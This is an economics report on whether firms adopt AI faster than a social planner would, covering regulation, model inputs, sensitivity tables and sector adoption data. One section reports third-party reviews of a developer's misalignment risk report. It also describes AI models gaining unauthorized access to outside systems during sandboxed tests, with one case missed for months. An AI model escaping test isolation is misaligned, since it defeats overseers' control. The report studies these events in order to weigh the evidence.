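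In the example of the three adopters, the AI Act's high-risk rules fall mainly on the hospital and the bank, the two that the planner would admit first. The hospital's scan reader and the bank's system for assessing personal loans would normally be high-risk. The social media company's system for ranking posts generally would not, although the Act's high-risk list does cover systems meant to influence how people vote. Large platforms also have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. One reason for the difference is that the high-risk list concentrates on harm to identifiable people, such as patients and loan applicants, while much of the social media company's harm falls on public debate.

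The Act also requires member states to set up ordinary sandboxes, where firms develop and test AI under supervision. *Robust Technology Regulation* notes that regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted some form of sandbox for financial technology by 2020.

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead regulate the developers of the most advanced AI models. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These duties are the same whether hospitals or social media companies use the model.

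These state laws therefore do little about the order in which sectors adopt the technology, and they set no limit on the speed of adoption. They may still improve both indirectly, since incident reports give regulators and adopters evidence about the danger. Rules for developers make more sense than rules for sectors if the main danger is a shared hazard that arises while a model is being built. The EU also regulates developers, with extra duties for those whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

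None of these laws has a charge or a waiting period that changes automatically as evidence accumulates. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend updating the rules as AI becomes more capable and society learns more about the risks. The European Commission can revise the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but the Act's timetable can also change for reasons other than new evidence about risk. The Act scheduled most of its high-risk rules for August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because the technical standards that firms needed were not ready.

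## What the evidence says about the size of the gap

To set a use tax or a waiting period for AI, a regulator would need a value for every input in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. They took some of their values for AI from one forecast, by Michael Chui and colleagues at the consultancy McKinsey, and one survey of AI experts, by the research group AI Impacts, and chose the rest themselves.

| Input | Value in 2024 | Basis | Kind | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
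|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth advantage | 0.6 or 1.8 points a year | Chui and colleagues' 2023 range of 0.6 to 3.6 points | Forecast | Executives' forecasts for their own firms |
| Initial quality gap | None | Assumption | Guess | Productivity and profit figures (measurement) |
| Initial belief | 20% | Twice the median in AI Impacts' 2022 survey | Survey, doubled by a guess | Outside reviews of one developer's models (expert judgment) |
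| Hazard rate | 0.05 a year | Assumed average wait of 20 years | Guess | Incident reports (partial measurement) and official forecasts |
| Chance of being stuck | 50% | Assumption | Guess | Surveys of how deeply firms use AI (indirect measurement) |
| Social damages | 1 to 5 times output | Assumption | Guess | Reports of cyberattacks and job losses (partial measurement) |
| Private damages | Square root of social damages | Illustration | Guess | Single cases, such as Meta's revenue from scam ads |

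### How much better the technology is

The executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 percent over three years. That is just under 0.5 percentage points a year, close to Acemoglu and Lensman's lower value and far below the rates at which faster progress calls for slower adoption. But the executives forecast the effect of partial use, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's model compares sectors that have switched completely. The executives also answered before most of the AI models of 2026 existed. The true advantage could therefore be considerably larger.

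Evidence on the initial quality gap is mixed. Yu and colleagues find no significant association between AI adoption and revenue per employee in the S&P 500. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the business association Eurochambres, Colajanni (2026) finds a positive association between AI adoption and labor productivity, strongest for image recognition and process automation. Neither result establishes causation, and more productive firms may adopt AI sooner.

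The gap may be negative at first. Among the technology firms that Yu and colleagues studied, net profit margins averaged 14.4 percent at firms that had not adopted AI, 12.4 percent at those that had built it into specific products or processes, and 17.4 percent at those that had integrated it deeply. The lower margin in the middle group fits the early losses that McElheran and colleagues found in manufacturing.

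### How well society is learning about the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman wrote their first draft in July 2023. Under their updating rule, the disaster-free time since then should have lowered a 20 percent belief in disaster to about 17 percent. Examining AI systems directly could teach people much faster than waiting, but only if the examiners would detect a real danger.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that the claim was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the success of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's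 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it redacted nothing.

Such doubts can make a favorable verdict much weaker evidence of safety. If a review always clears a safe technology and would expose a dangerous one 80 percent of the time, a favorable verdict lowers a 20 percent belief that the technology is dangerous to 4.8 percent, as much as 32 years without a disaster would. If the review would expose a dangerous technology only 20 percent of the time, the belief falls to 16.7 percent, as much as it would after four and a half years without a disaster. The reviewers' reservations suggest that October's verdict is closer to the second case. It may be even weaker evidence about the technology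 as a whole, because a model that is safe for lack of capability is little evidence that its successors will be safe.

METR had much better access for two further assessments in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, everyone shares one belief, but here METR saw evidence that competition between developers kept from the public.

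Developers can also overlook warnings in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Because near misses can go unnoticed for months, a year without reported incidents is weaker evidence of safety.

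### One disaster or a gradual rise in harm

In the model, damage begins with a single event that everyone notices, but the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 followed a different pattern. At the start of November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

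When harm grows gradually, regulators have time to measure it and respond, which is a reason to adopt faster than the model implies. But no single event prompts firms to stop, and a government facing a slow rise in attacks may never find any one attack serious enough to justify withdrawing the technology.

Smaller incidents should also change what people believe. Suppose serious incidents happen on average once every five years if the technology is dangerous and once every ten years if it is safe. For someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, a single incident should raise that estimate to 33 percent. It then takes about seven years without another incident for the estimate to return to 20 percent.

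The attacks also fit the model badly because the harm comes from the attackers' use of AI, and the victims may not use it at all. If every bank returned to its old technology, criminals would still have the open models. This kind of harm can therefore persist even if every legitimate adopter can switch back, and slower adoption by banks would do little to prevent it.

The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. If any such attack counted as the model's disaster, the annual risk would be far above the 1 percent the model starts with. But most of these attacks would probably do much less damage than that disaster, after which each stuck sector does harm worth at least its whole output every year.

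Mass unemployment is another harm that Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 95.7 percent of US firms in a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to February 2026 said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months. Another 2.3 percent reported an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. A firm cannot report jobs that its use of AI destroyed at a competitor, so the survey could miss some losses. In the model, social damages begin only after a disaster, so small job losses today are weak evidence about the size of those damages.

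### Which input changes the gap most

The next table changes one input at a time and recalculates both the equilibrium and the planner's path. It shows when the most harmful sector adopts, how much earlier that is than on the planner's path, and the total loss from letting firms decide. Losses are present values, with first-year output under the old technology set to 100.

| Changed input | Firm adopts (year) | Planner adopts (year) | Years too early | Total loss |
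|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline, square-root private damages) | 30.5 | 43.1 | 13 | 34 |
| New technology starts 10% better | 24.7 | 38.8 | 14 | 61 |
| Initial belief of 10% instead of 20% | 21.5 | 32.3 | 11 | 25 |
| Hazard rate doubled | 24.6 | 31.6 | 7 | 16 |
| Chance of being stuck halved | 22.3 | 33.5 | 11 | 25 |
| Highest social damages doubled to 10 | 35.9 | 54.2 | 18 | 87 |
| Growth of 3.8% instead of 2.6% | 40.4 | 58.9 | 19 | 350 |
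| Firms bear damages only up to the value of their output | 18.1 | 43.1 | 25 | 170 |

Measured in years, the gap depends most on how much of the harm firms bear. In the last row, the share borne by the most harmful firms falls from 45 to 20 percent, and the gap nearly doubles. That change in the share is about as large as the halvings and doublings in the rows above. If those firms bore only a tenth of the harm, they would adopt about 35 years too early. The surveys of business AI use cited here don't measure this share.

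Faster growth produces the largest loss, but that figure depends heavily on the distant future. With the growth advantage that executives expect, the gap would be about 12 years, almost the same as in the baseline.

A positive initial quality gap hardly changes how many years too early firms adopt, but it nearly doubles the loss. Adoption begins in year 10 instead of year 18. By year 20, 49 percent of firms use the technology, compared with 18 percent of sectors on the planner's path. In the baseline, the figures for that year are 7 and 3 percent. Each year of early adoption now causes a larger expected loss because less is known about the danger when firms adopt.

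These effects compound. If the technology starts 10 percent better and firms also bear damages only up to the value of their output, the most harmful sector adopts 29 years too early and the loss is about 360, more than ten times the baseline.

### Which sectors are adopting first

By the start of November 2026, 25 percent of US firms used AI in some part of their business, up from 17 percent a year earlier, according to Census Bureau data collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Earlier figures are not comparable because the Bureau asked only about use in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. In October 2026 the Bureau also replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term, though this seems to have had little effect on the answers.

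Adoption is also rising quickly in Europe. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20 percent of EU businesses used AI in 2025. In Germany, the share rose from 26 percent in 2025 to 37 percent in 2026, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in a year.

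The table below compares sectors. The US figures are for early May 2026 and come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), except those for health care, which come from Kent Applied. The EU figures come from data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The Finnish figures come from Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026), the fuller Finnish-language release. The last column uses Yu and colleagues' stricter measure for the S&P 500.

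| Sector | US, any use, 2026 | EU, any use, 2025 | Finland, any use, 2026 | S&P 500, in production or deeper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 40% | Over 60% | 96% | 77% (software and services) |
| Professional services | – | 40% | 79% | 36% |
| Finance | 34% | – | – | 8% of banks, 29% of diversified financial firms |
| Health care | 20% | – | – | 31% |
| Utilities | – | 34% | – | 3% |
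| Transport | – | Mostly under 12% | 36% | 23% |
| Retail | 14% | – | – | 12% |
| Construction | – | Mostly under 12% | 32% | – |

The early adopters do not look like the low-damage sectors the planner would choose. The information sector leads in every column and includes the platforms that could spread disinformation. Construction, which seems less able to harm people across the whole economy, is near the bottom. Education also adopts early in the United States, where the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* lists it among the leading sectors. Schools may be unable to reverse adoption, which would be a reason for the planner to delay it.

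Some firms with a lot to lose are more careful. In 2025, 85 percent of S&P 500 banks had built AI into specific products or processes without yet relying on it financially, and none had integrated it deeply. This fits the model's prediction for firms that would bear much of the harm themselves, although bank regulation could produce the same pattern. Simple rates of use can also exaggerate the danger. A third of European utilities use AI for something, but only 3 percent of S&P 500 utilities use it in production or more deeply.

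AI clearly suits software firms better than builders, but a sector with damages of 5 would need a very large productivity advantage to adopt first. At the initial belief of 20 percent, the planner would let it adopt immediately only if the new technology made it about 2.2 times as productive. If the sector's chance of being stuck were 5 percent instead of 50, a productivity gain of 16 percent would be enough.

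### Why fast adoption need not be excessive

In the baseline, no sector adopts before year 18, either on the planner's path or in equilibrium. Yet a quarter of US firms already use AI. The gap between the two paths cannot explain this, because even in equilibrium firms would not have adopted yet. Some of the baseline values must be wrong for today's AI, and whether firms are adopting too early depends on which values are wrong.

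If a firm expects AI to raise its output by 1.4 percent, believes there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and would bear damages equal to its output after a disaster, it should adopt only if its chance of being stuck with the technology is below 3 percent. A firm that adopts for such a small gain must therefore think that AI is safer or easier to withdraw than in the baseline, or that others will bear most of the harm. The adoption rate is the same in each case, but the planner might also want the firm to adopt if it is right about the safety or the ease of withdrawal. If it is only counting on others to bear the harm, it is probably adopting too early.

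Some evidence suggests that firms still use AI lightly enough to withdraw it fairly easily, as a firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters can go back to writing them itself. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that firms using AI employed 32 percent of workers around the end of 2025, but that most used it for a limited range of purposes. Yu and colleagues classify 11 percent of S&P 500 firms as having integrated AI deeply.

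With different but plausible inputs, even the planner would adopt quickly. If the new technology starts 10 percent better, the initial belief is 10 percent, and a sector has a one in ten chance of being stuck, the planner puts 48 percent of sectors on the new technology at once. With the same inputs and square-root private damages, every firm in the model would adopt at once. Real firms are slower, partly because they have to reorganize their work first, which the model omits. Actual adoption could therefore be below the planner's level in some sectors, even though firms ignore part of the harm. Benefits to other firms and learning through use could strengthen the case for adopting faster.

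That case weakens as AI becomes harder to remove. Statistics Finland reports that 55 percent of enterprises used AI in 2026, but only 27 percent had documented guidelines or practices for its use. To estimate the chance that a firm would be stuck with the technology, statistical agencies would need to ask how long the firm would take to return to its old methods and whether it still had the staff to do so. To estimate private damages, they would also need to know who would pay if the technology caused harm.
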